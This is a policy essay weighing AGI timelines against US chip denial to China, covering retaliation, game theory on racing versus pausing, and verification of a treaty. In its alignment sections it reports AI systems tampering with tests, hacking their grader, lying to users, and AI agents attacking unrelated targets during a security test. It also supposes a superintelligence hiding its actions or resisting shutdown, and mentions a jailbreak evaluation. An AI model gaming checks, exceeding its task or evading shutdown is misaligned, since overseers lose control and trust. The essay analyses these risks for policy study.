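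A particular sale to China may not displace another. The H20s that Nvidia wrote off in 2025 already existed and had been designed for China, so selling them there would have taken little from other customers. Making new H200s for China would displace other chips if memory limits production. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 has 279 gigabytes of the same type, so two H200s use about as much as one B300. Tom's Hardware lists the B300 at two and a half times the 8-bit speed of one H200. If Nvidia made two H200s for China instead of one B300 for other customers, those customers would lose about 25% more processing power than China gained.

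The official conditions for H200 exports require the seller to show that American customers won't face shortages. This is hard to verify because Nvidia decides how to divide its memory and factory time months before it has finished chips to sell. The conditions also don't protect buyers in other countries, such as Japan or Brazil.

Selling chips to China reduces the American compute advantage mostly through the chips China gains, and less through the chips American buyers lose. Another million H100-equivalents for China would reduce the advantage from 5:1 to about 3.7:1. If all of those chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, the ratio would fall to 3.4:1.

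Scarcity weakens the commercial case more. If Nvidia can sell its entire output anyway, Huang's "marginal sale" to China may not be an additional sale. It brings in extra revenue only if the Chinese customer pays more than another buyer would, and the government's 25% cut makes that harder. If Huang was right that shortages last two or three years, sales to China will bring in much more additional money from about 2029, when Nvidia has chips to spare. For someone who expects AGI before then, selling now would mean giving China compute during the years when America gains the least from the sales.

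### Selling now and cutting off supplies later

In one version of the market-share case, which Huang didn't make, the nearness of AGI is a reason to sell chips to China. The United States could keep China dependent on American chips, then cut off supplies when AGI was close. If Chinese companies had neglected their own chips in the meantime, they would have no replacement.

Ben Thompson, who interviewed Huang for Stratechery, supports part of this approach. He thinks it is "precisely backwards" to restrict chips while letting China buy the equipment to make them, especially as chips are harder to track than the equipment. Selling chips but not the equipment would keep China dependent for longer. But new limits on equipment would take about five years to affect Chinese models, so this policy suits someone who expects AGI in the 2030s better than someone who expects it in 2028.

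Washington would also need to time the cut-off well. Because training takes time, a cut-off one year before AGI would hardly affect China's models. Washington would have to act about two years ahead, on a forecast that many experts would dispute, and Nvidia would have a strong incentive to argue for waiting. If AGI came earlier than forecast, China would have its full stock of American chips.

Beijing would also have to let its companies become dependent on American chips, which it is now trying to prevent. In 2025 Washington banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules, then allowed it again within months in return for a share of the revenue. Chinese officials have little reason to expect future supplies of American chips to be more secure.

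## How China may respond to chip denial

Supporters of chip denial assume that China's response will harm the United States less than slowing Chinese AI helps it. Beijing has strong reasons to respond. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports that, before the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. China could withhold minerals, concentrate its remaining compute in fewer organisations or keep its research secret. It could also threaten Taiwan's chip factories or sabotage American AI projects, either of which could start a war.

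### Critical minerals

China dominates the supply of several materials that American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to official American estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A Chinese export ban does the most harm to buyers that have small stocks and no other supplier.

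China has already used minerals to retaliate against chip controls. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. China's better-known controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, arose from a dispute over tariffs. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China restricted seven of these metals in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and widened the restrictions in October. The pressure helped make Washington back down. After the two presidents met in South Korea in late October, China suspended its additional rare-earth controls and the 2024 ban for a year.

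The truce came to depend on an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology controls and China kept exporting the minerals. Neither side fully kept to it. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. In June 2026, two weeks after the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies, Beijing imposed export controls on ten American entities, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*, these controls are largely symbolic for magnet exports but are likely to raise costs and cause delays for American companies trying to build their own supply chain.

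The November rule was a more serious breach. On November 17 China's Commerce Ministry said the rule went against the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban until January 27, 2027. It had extended the pause on rare-earth controls earlier in the month, before the rule came out. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told Voice of America that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remained in force.

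Beijing probably cares about chips despite its restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China badly needs to stop further controls and sees President Trump as its best hope. Reimposing rare-earth controls would wreck the truce, but the truce expires on January 10, and the short extensions let Beijing soon threaten those controls again.

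China has also restricted other exports, announcing on November 30 that exporters would need licences for certain legged robots from December 29. Xinhua's official account, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), cites national security and non-proliferation, since armies can use the robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that the controls could also give China leverage. But they hurt China too. Shares in the robot maker Unitree, which earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, fell 8% after the announcement.

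A dispute over China's new business regulations could affect chip denial more directly. Ahead of the presidents' meeting planned for December 14 and 15 in Miami, American agencies warned that China could use the regulations to seize the assets of companies that obey American export controls. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports Beijing's reply that the regulations target no particular country. The November rule relies on suppliers to investigate who uses their chips, and the risk of seizure would give a supplier with a factory in China a reason to investigate less thoroughly.

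So far, the toughest limit on remote access has not led China to reinstate its mineral ban. The threat of a ban may do more to weaken denial than a ban itself would, because it gives Washington a reason to postpone controls, enforce them loosely or trade them away. President Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within 10 months. That seems optimistic, because mines and refineries usually take years to build. If he is wrong, China's leverage will last through most of the period that people who expect AGI soon care about.

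### A larger state-led effort

The Chinese government could also respond by deciding who gets the remaining chips. Suppose denial halves the compute China would otherwise have, and the government triples the leading lab's share from 10% to 30%. That lab would then have one and a half times the compute it would have had without denial. It could train a stronger model, though the country would still have only half as many chips for running models.

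Early reactions to the November rule suggest that smaller Chinese labs will suffer most. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia, and that the rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model from November until at least the first quarter of 2027. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* explains that such labs make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income, large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and priority access to the best Chinese ones. Even so, Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow.

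If small labs fail, their researchers and chips might pass to a few large companies, which the government could direct more easily. But a Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that engineers will leave the country for computing power. A single national project would also end the competition among labs that has helped China keep up. Public money can't quickly buy chips that factories can't yet make, and more spending on domestic chipmaking would mostly help in the 2030s. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 should therefore worry more about Beijing reallocating the chips China already has.

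### More secrecy

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) describes it as China's answer to the American chip controls, though it came a month before the November rule and so can't be a response to that rule in particular. According to AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*, Kyle Chan sees the later robot export controls as part of a broader wave of measures that give Beijing more control over technologies in which China leads.

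If China responded to chip denial by keeping its AI research and models secret, American labs would lose access to Chinese research that they can now read for free. Without published models to test, American officials would also find it harder to judge how far behind China is. They might assume that a secret Chinese project is close to AGI and rush their own labs, or assume that China is far behind and be surprised.

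Denying China chips may strengthen the case for secrecy in Beijing, but selling it more chips would not guarantee openness, because labs have other reasons to be secretive. Chinese labs have more to protect as they improve, and the leading American labs stopped publishing their best methods without facing a foreign embargo. But a lab that hides its models loses foreign users and the outside developers who improve open ones.

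### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's. If China could buy as many of them as it wanted, a war or blockade that stopped production would hurt Chinese AI as well as American AI. If Washington denies China these chips, a stoppage would mainly hurt the United States and its allies. Denial therefore reduces the harm China would suffer from disrupting the factories and increases its relative gain.

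China could gain a lot from a blockade. If it stopped nine-tenths of Nvidia's production and left Huawei's untouched, the computing power of Nvidia's annual output would fall from about 25 times Huawei's to about 2.5 times. In practice, Huawei's production would suffer too, because a war would disrupt its supplies of foreign parts and materials.

However, AI chips are only a small part of what China would put at risk in a war over Taiwan. China could end up fighting a nuclear-armed country and could lose much of its seaborne trade, as well as the ordinary Taiwanese chips in its phones and cars, which the AI controls don't cover. Its claim to Taiwan also long predates the demand for AI chips. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told NDTV Profit that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything "other than maybe Taiwan", which suggests that officials there see the two as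 separate grievances.

Selling chips to China might not give it much more reason to protect Taiwan's chip factories. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, so it is reducing its dependence on Taiwan whatever Washington allows. The United States can reduce its own dependence by making more chips at home, but new factories take years to build, so this helps little if AGI is close.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. That is plausible, but the two countries could race just as hard while trading chips, so the argument doesn't show how much denial adds to the risk of war. Even a small increase could matter. If a war would harm the United States 20 times as much as a clear lead in AI would benefit it, raising the chance of war by one percentage point would cancel out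 a 20-point increase in the chance of getting that lead. Nobody has reliable estimates of either increase.

An early date for AGI strengthens the Taiwan argument. Compute is growing so fast that a year without any new chips would leave the United States with less than half the compute it would otherwise have had. A Chinese government that expected American AGI in three years would therefore have a motive to act against Taiwan soon, while one that expected it in fifteen could wait for its own factories to improve.

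### Sabotage of AI projects

China could also attack the American projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each country refrains from trying to dominate through AI because it expects rivals to disable the attempt. They model MAIM on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return.

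The argument is that if a rival built superintelligence and lost control of it, every country would be in danger, and if the rival kept control, the others would be at its mercy. Other countries therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could start with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training data or bribe insiders to tamper with the model. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it.

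Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default, because large AI projects are hard to defend. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff from becoming a war, they recommend that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities and let rivals verify what the largest ones are doing.

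MAIM is not an argument for selling chips to China. The paper opposes unrestricted chip sales and recommends that governments track chips to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. But it also argues that great powers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If so, the better chip denial works, the more reason China has to attack American AI projects. Denial also leaves China with fewer large AI projects to lose if America retaliates in kind.

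Critics doubt that the threat would work so neatly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence requires clear limits that each side can monitor, and the ability and will to punish violations. Labs would need security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing models but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and sabotage the labs. It also notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation, and that even sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. A government might reasonably expect its rival to hesitate before carrying out the threat.

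The trigger for sabotage is also hard to detect. Spy satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or running AI systems that do research to improve the next model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that sabotage could stop advances that come from efficient algorithms or from training spread over many sites, since neither offers one big target. If labs learned to resist hackers and insiders, missiles would be the only remaining threat, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

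These objections make MAIM an unreliable way to keep the peace, but they don't make sabotage unlikely. China could try it, misjudge the American reaction and start a wider conflict. If the threat of sabotage did work, the United States would have to stop short of a decisive advantage, and denial would be worth less to anyone who supports it as a way to gain one. Denial would still have some value to those who want only a modest lead, provided Beijing could tell that this was the aim.

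### Whether Beijing expects AGI soon

A belief that AGI is near raises the value of chip denial to Washington. It raises the cost of accepting denial for Beijing only if Beijing shares the belief. Let *p* be the chance that Chinese leaders give to AGI arriving while the controls still hurt them, *D* the harm they would then suffer, *s* the chance that retaliation gets the controls lifted, and *R* the cost of retaliating. Retaliation is worthwhile for them if

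*p* × *s* × *D* > *R*

Chinese leaders who expected AGI in 2028 would fight chip controls that they would tolerate if they thought AGI was remote. If retaliating would hurt China a tenth as much as the harm it is meant to prevent, and has a 50% chance of preventing it, they should retaliate once the probability of that harm (*p*) exceeds 20%.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Beijing says it wants specialised AI throughout its industries to raise productivity and living standards, rather than AGI in the American sense of an all-powerful superintelligence. President Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins." The Chinese position could be sincere, but it would also suit a government that wanted to seem unthreatening while its companies caught up.

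Beijing's conduct is better evidence, and most of it fits the official position. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would hardly keep H200s from its own labs to help Huawei, or answer the November rule by extending a mineral truce. Chinese commentators also seem fairly relaxed about being behind. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the two countries' best models "could persist for quite some time", but that China could match or beat America at making practical AI cheap and widely available.

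Some of China's leading AI companies, however, are openly trying to build AGI, and Daniel Remler of CNAS told the Los Angeles Times that AI progress is increasingly important to Xi Jinping's strategic goals. Beijing's anger about export controls shows that it values compute, but it would value compute for ordinary economic and military reasons even if it didn't expect AGI soon. On balance, Chinese leaders don't appear to be acting as if AGI were imminent, though outsiders know little about what they say in private.

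If Beijing does not expect AGI soon, denial is safer now than it would be if both governments had short timelines, because Beijing has less reason to risk a war over chips it regards as useful but replaceable. This could change quickly. Each time Washington tightens the controls and describes superintelligence as a prize for one winner, it gives Chinese leaders a reason to take the idea more seriously. A startling new American model could have the same effect faster.

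Beijing's treatment of the H200 may give an early sign of such a change. Traders reportedly hold a large number of the chips in Hong Kong, and Hindustan Times suggests that Beijing could let them into the mainland gradually to ease the shortage. That would fit its present policy of protecting Huawei. Suddenly admitting all of them and asking for more would suggest that Beijing had begun to care more about compute in the next year or two than about self-sufficiency in the 2030s.

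## Whether unsolved alignment favours a pause or cooperation instead

The case for denying China chips assumes that the country that builds AGI first will control it, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. If it is still unsolved when AGI arrives, the first country to build AGI could lose control of it and gain nothing from being early. Some people who expect AGI soon therefore want the United States and China to slow down or stop together, but they disagree about whether denying China chips makes that more likely or less.

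### Why arriving first might not be a victory

Developers can't reliably tell from a model's weights what goals it has learned, and a model can score well in training without having learned the goals they intended. For instance, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues observe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that today's models exploit such loopholes and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. People can often catch a weak model doing this and retrain it, but a system that outperformed them at everything might hide what it was doing or stop them from switching it off. It would then hardly matter whether an American or Chinese developer had built it.

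In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group could take over computers across the internet. The attack did little damage and was a far smaller failure than losing control of AGI would be, but the agents still pursued a goal in ways their developer had not intended.

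Estimates of the danger are opinions rather than measurements. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think developers are not on course to solve alignment in time. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

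The danger of losing control of an AI is greatest in the future that supporters of chip denial most often describe, where the first country to build AGI gains a sudden, overwhelming advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI able to defeat every foreign army would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. For the advantage to be decisive, the AI would probably have to improve too fast for rivals to respond, which would also leave its developers the least time to test their methods of control. Anyone who values arriving first more because they expect such an advantage should therefore also raise their estimate of the risk of losing control.

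### A game of racing and restraint

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between racing to build AGI and restraining their labs, and each country scores the outcome from 0 to 10. Building aligned AGI first is worth 10. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a disaster in which nobody controls the AI. If both countries hold back, each gets 6, because it stays safe but goes without the benefits of AGI for now. Let *a* be the chance that the first AGI is aligned. A country that races alone has an expected score of 10*a*. If both race and each has an even chance of winning, each has an expected score of 5*a*.

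If alignment is nearly solved and *a* is 0.9, the scores are as follows, with the American score first.

| | China restrains its labs | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains its labs | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| The United States races | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, since 9 beats 6 and 4.5 beats 0. Both therefore race and get 4.5, although both would have preferred 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

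If *a* is only 0.4, winning is worth much less.

| | China restrains its labs | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains its labs | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, because it scores 2 and restraint scores 0. But if the rival holds back, restraint now scores 6 and racing 4. With the scores used here, restraint becomes the better reply to restraint when *a* falls below 0.6. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as each country expects the other to comply. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

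Trust doesn't have to be complete. A country that gives probability *p* to the other's restraint should hold back if

6*p* > 10*ap* + 5*a*(1 − *p*)

At *a* = 0.4 this requires *p* to be above 50%, and at *a* = 0.2 only above 20%. Katzke and Futerman's own example has a bigger gap between the outcomes. Mutual restraint gives each side 10 and a mutual race gives each 1, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival 0. With those scores, either side should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. Inspections could therefore miss much of the cheating and still be worth having.

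Governments act on what they believe *a* to be, whatever its true value. If Washington thinks *a* is 0.9, it will race, and Beijing will race in reply even if it thinks *a* is 0.4. A government that sees some danger may still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. A treaty would have to bring the second figure below 10% to change its mind. A government that thought extinction much worse than Chinese domination would accept a higher chance of China building superintelligence.

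Chip denial makes China more willing to accept a deal to hold back and the United States less willing. If denial raises America's chance of winning a race from 50% to 80%, with *a* still at 0.4, a mutual race is worth 3.2 to the United States and 0.8 to China. The United States should then hold back only if it is at least 62% sure that China will, whereas China needs to be only 29% sure that the United States will. But if the deal would leave China permanently behind, so that mutual restraint were worth only 3 to it instead of 6, China would do better by breaking the deal, which would give it 4.

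### Denial as an obstacle to a deal

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence, but not chip controls as such. They distinguish racing from trying to keep a general technological advantage, which had long been American policy. Their argument counts against denying China chips only if doing so is part of a race, or if Beijing believes it is.

Some people who want a pause argue that if superintelligence is close, the United States should ease its chip controls. They say the world would need an international pause almost at once, and China won't agree to one without some trust in the United States. Restrictions on AI chips, they argue, destroy trust between the two countries on AI, where they need it. In their view, denying China chips would make sense only for someone confident that an American superintelligence would turn out well and a Chinese one would not. They see no grounds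 for that confidence, because nobody can yet align a superintelligence.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a related objection in a comment on *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blog post that attacked Washington for giving away its advantage in chips. Mowshowitz had written that a government determined to win should at least try to win. Ngo asked whether trying to win wasn't the opposite of promoting cooperation. Another reader answered that Mowshowitz didn't want anyone to build superintelligence soon, and supported the chip controls for that reason as well.

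The size of the American lead may affect the chances of a treaty more than Chinese resentment does. Beijing is unlikely to sign a treaty that makes China permanently inferior in AI, so any limit on capabilities would probably have to be the same for both countries. The further ahead the United States is, the more it would give up by accepting such a limit. The history of nuclear arms control partly supports this. The first Soviet-American agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States was well ahead, which suggests that a weaker country may accept a rule that restrains both sides if it fears what the rule forbids.

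There is little evidence that selling chips to China would build trust. After Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing limited the purchases, and no agreement to restrain AI followed. But this was a weak test because the offer excluded better chips.

If Washington eases controls as a gesture, it also can't take back the chips sold as a result. Keeping the controls leaves it able to lift them within weeks in exchange for inspections. This favours waiting for such a deal, provided Chinese officials believe that Washington would really lift the controls.

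### Spending a lead on safety

Anthropic thinks denying China chips makes caution easier. In its account of 2028, if Chinese rivals were just behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thinks talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. It has some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. But the test measures protection against misuse, so it is weak evidence about whether either country could control AGI.

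In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that companies use the lead to slow the growth in capabilities without stopping training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from models that weak. He now thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then coordinate with other companies in democratic countries, and eventually with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

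The arithmetic of such a plan is simple at first. If American labs work at a fraction *v* of their normal speed for *T* months while Chinese labs carry on as before, the lead shrinks by

(1 − *v*) × *T*

months. With a 12-month lead, the United States could halt for six months, or work at half speed for a year, and still be six months ahead. With a six-month lead, the same slowdown would use up all of it. Scher and colleagues likewise think that an American pause without China would buy only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If denial were what had lengthened the lead from 6 months to 12, it would have paid for the entire slowdown.

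The calculation may exaggerate how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down, because Chinese labs learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would close much of the gap at their usual speed by copying existing work. They would then have nothing left to copy, so overtaking would be harder than catching up. ChinaTalk concludes that if American labs' compute or their use of AI in research were restricted, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If labs kept building models but released them later, the real gap might widen.

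America would also keep its lead in compute during a slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the lead at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI improves. ChinaTalk's earlier count, which included smuggled and rented chips, implies a ratio nearer five to one. Even at that ratio, if both countries started with the same share of their compute in research, American labs could give up half of their research compute and still have about two and a half times as much as Chinese labs. Parrack lists the failure of export controls among the objections to his plan, so it depends to some extent on denying China chips.

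Six months may be far too little time to make AGI safe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of losing control and that each year of work on alignment halves it. Six months would reduce the risk to 14% and two years to 5%, but getting below 1% would take more than four years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

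Chip denial is a poor fallback if it begins only after talks fail, because a ban on sales takes a year or two to have much effect on Chinese models. A government that wanted to keep Lifland's second option open would have to maintain the controls while it negotiated, which might make the talks harder. Amodei avoids this choice by putting the lead first, but he accepts less time for alignment. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes Amodei's admission that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

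A longer lead also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it for safety. American companies compete mostly with one another, so OpenAI would still feel pressure from Anthropic if every Chinese lab closed. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. His second essay, published on November 30, proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they include risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Without such a law, denying China chips might give American labs a longer lead and leave them racing as hard as before. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model until January is a small sign that at least one company would not race as hard.

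In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction in seeking an overwhelming lead in a technology that might escape human control. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside factories, alliances and armies. The contradiction disappears if the lead is only time held in reserve, but returns if companies or the government decide to use it to reach superintelligence first.

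### Chips as the means of enforcing a pause

MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Under its draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ total operations and would have to approve and monitor any between 10²² and 10²⁴. No lab could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

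To enforce the limits, governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones as they left the factory, and move them all into data centres that inspectors could visit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000. Running at half its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations, but two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

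Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, because such algorithms could make training runs below the limits more dangerous each year. This would be harder to enforce than limits on hardware. They propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and concede that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead, expose some secrets and give up useful AI.

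Export controls appear in this plan too, but they apply mainly to countries that refuse to join. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement, in which members deny advanced hardware to outsiders and chips report their computing use to a new international agency. China would be inside such a system. So these proposals justify controlling who gets chips, but not denying them to China unconditionally.

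Thane Ruthenis, another reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post in 2025, thought that keeping chips in Western hands would make a ban on AGI research easier to enforce or to negotiate with China. He called this a fairly solid argument, but said he would give up the advantage if that delayed AGI by a few years. He thought American mistakes that let China get more chips might cause such a delay, because China would either use the chips less well or not use them to pursue AGI at all. He wrote this before most of the recent progress by Chinese labs. Several of those labs are now openly trying to build AGI, so giving China more chips looks less likely to delay it.

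For the shortest timelines, David Manheim preferred international cooperation to new controls, but a treaty also takes time. Governments would have to negotiate it and then locate millions of chips, and MIRI doesn't claim that the political will exists. If AGI is one year away, an emergency halt by the few companies at the frontier seems more achievable than a full treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

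In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), they asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. So they asked mainly for the means to slow down. IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

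Amodei's September essay won support from competitors, including OpenAI head Sam Altman, who agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and within two days Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with "technological barriers," as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

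This response is the best evidence from 2026 that denying China chips obstructs restraint in AI development. By putting a slowdown and a chip embargo in the same plan, Amodei made it easy for Beijing to dismiss both. But Chinese officials might have rejected any plan that preserved an American lead, and President Trump opposed this one even though it included the embargo.

Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House didn't define an incident, so it is unclear whether either government would have to report an attack by escaped agents, like the one on Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the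 talks must not "drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out anything like MIRI's agreement for now.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new rule on remote access to chips took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had helped to draft the latest curbs, attended the meeting. He said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff (2026) carried both accounts and also reported Bessent as saying that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips. According to the Straits Times, the official Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

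Denying China chips therefore didn't stop the two governments from talking about AI, even in the week of a new restriction. Their first official AI dialogue, in 2024, also took place under export controls. This counts against the claim that cooperation has to wait until Washington eases the controls. But the leaders committed to little in Shenzhen. Neither promised to limit training, slow research or admit inspectors, and a promise to keep people involved in military decisions is very hard to check from outside.

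The meetings lend little support to Anthropic's belief that a large lead makes talks more productive, because the American lead was still only about half a year. They also don't show that denial prevented a stronger agreement, since President Trump wanted to win and Beijing didn't appear to expect AGI soon. In terms of the game above, neither government seemed to believe that *a* was low enough to make restraint its best choice.

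### Verifying a pause, including on China's own chips

Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could spot. They admit that verification would become harder if labs could spread training over many sites or needed far less compute. Verification is already harder than they suggest, because satellites can't show what a data centre's chips are doing.

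Inspectors would need a list of every large group of chips, regular access to the buildings that house them, and some way to tell training from ordinary use. MIRI would begin with people on site and later rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips. Each government would also want to question the other's researchers. Katzke and Futerman, citing work on why arms control is rare, describe the difficulty as a trade-off between transparency and security. Too little access leaves each side unsure that the other is complying, while too much reveals military or commercial secrets. They hope to ease this trade-off by keeping the largest training clusters separate from the computers that armed forces use.

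Nvidia's sales records would help inspectors start tracing many American chips, but tracing Chinese chips would require access that only Beijing can give. If 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, or about 8,800 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, went to a secret data centre, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 32 hours at half speed. A run a thousand times larger would take them more than three and a half years. Inspectors who missed 1% of the output could still prevent the largest secret runs for some time, but they couldn't enforce MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations.

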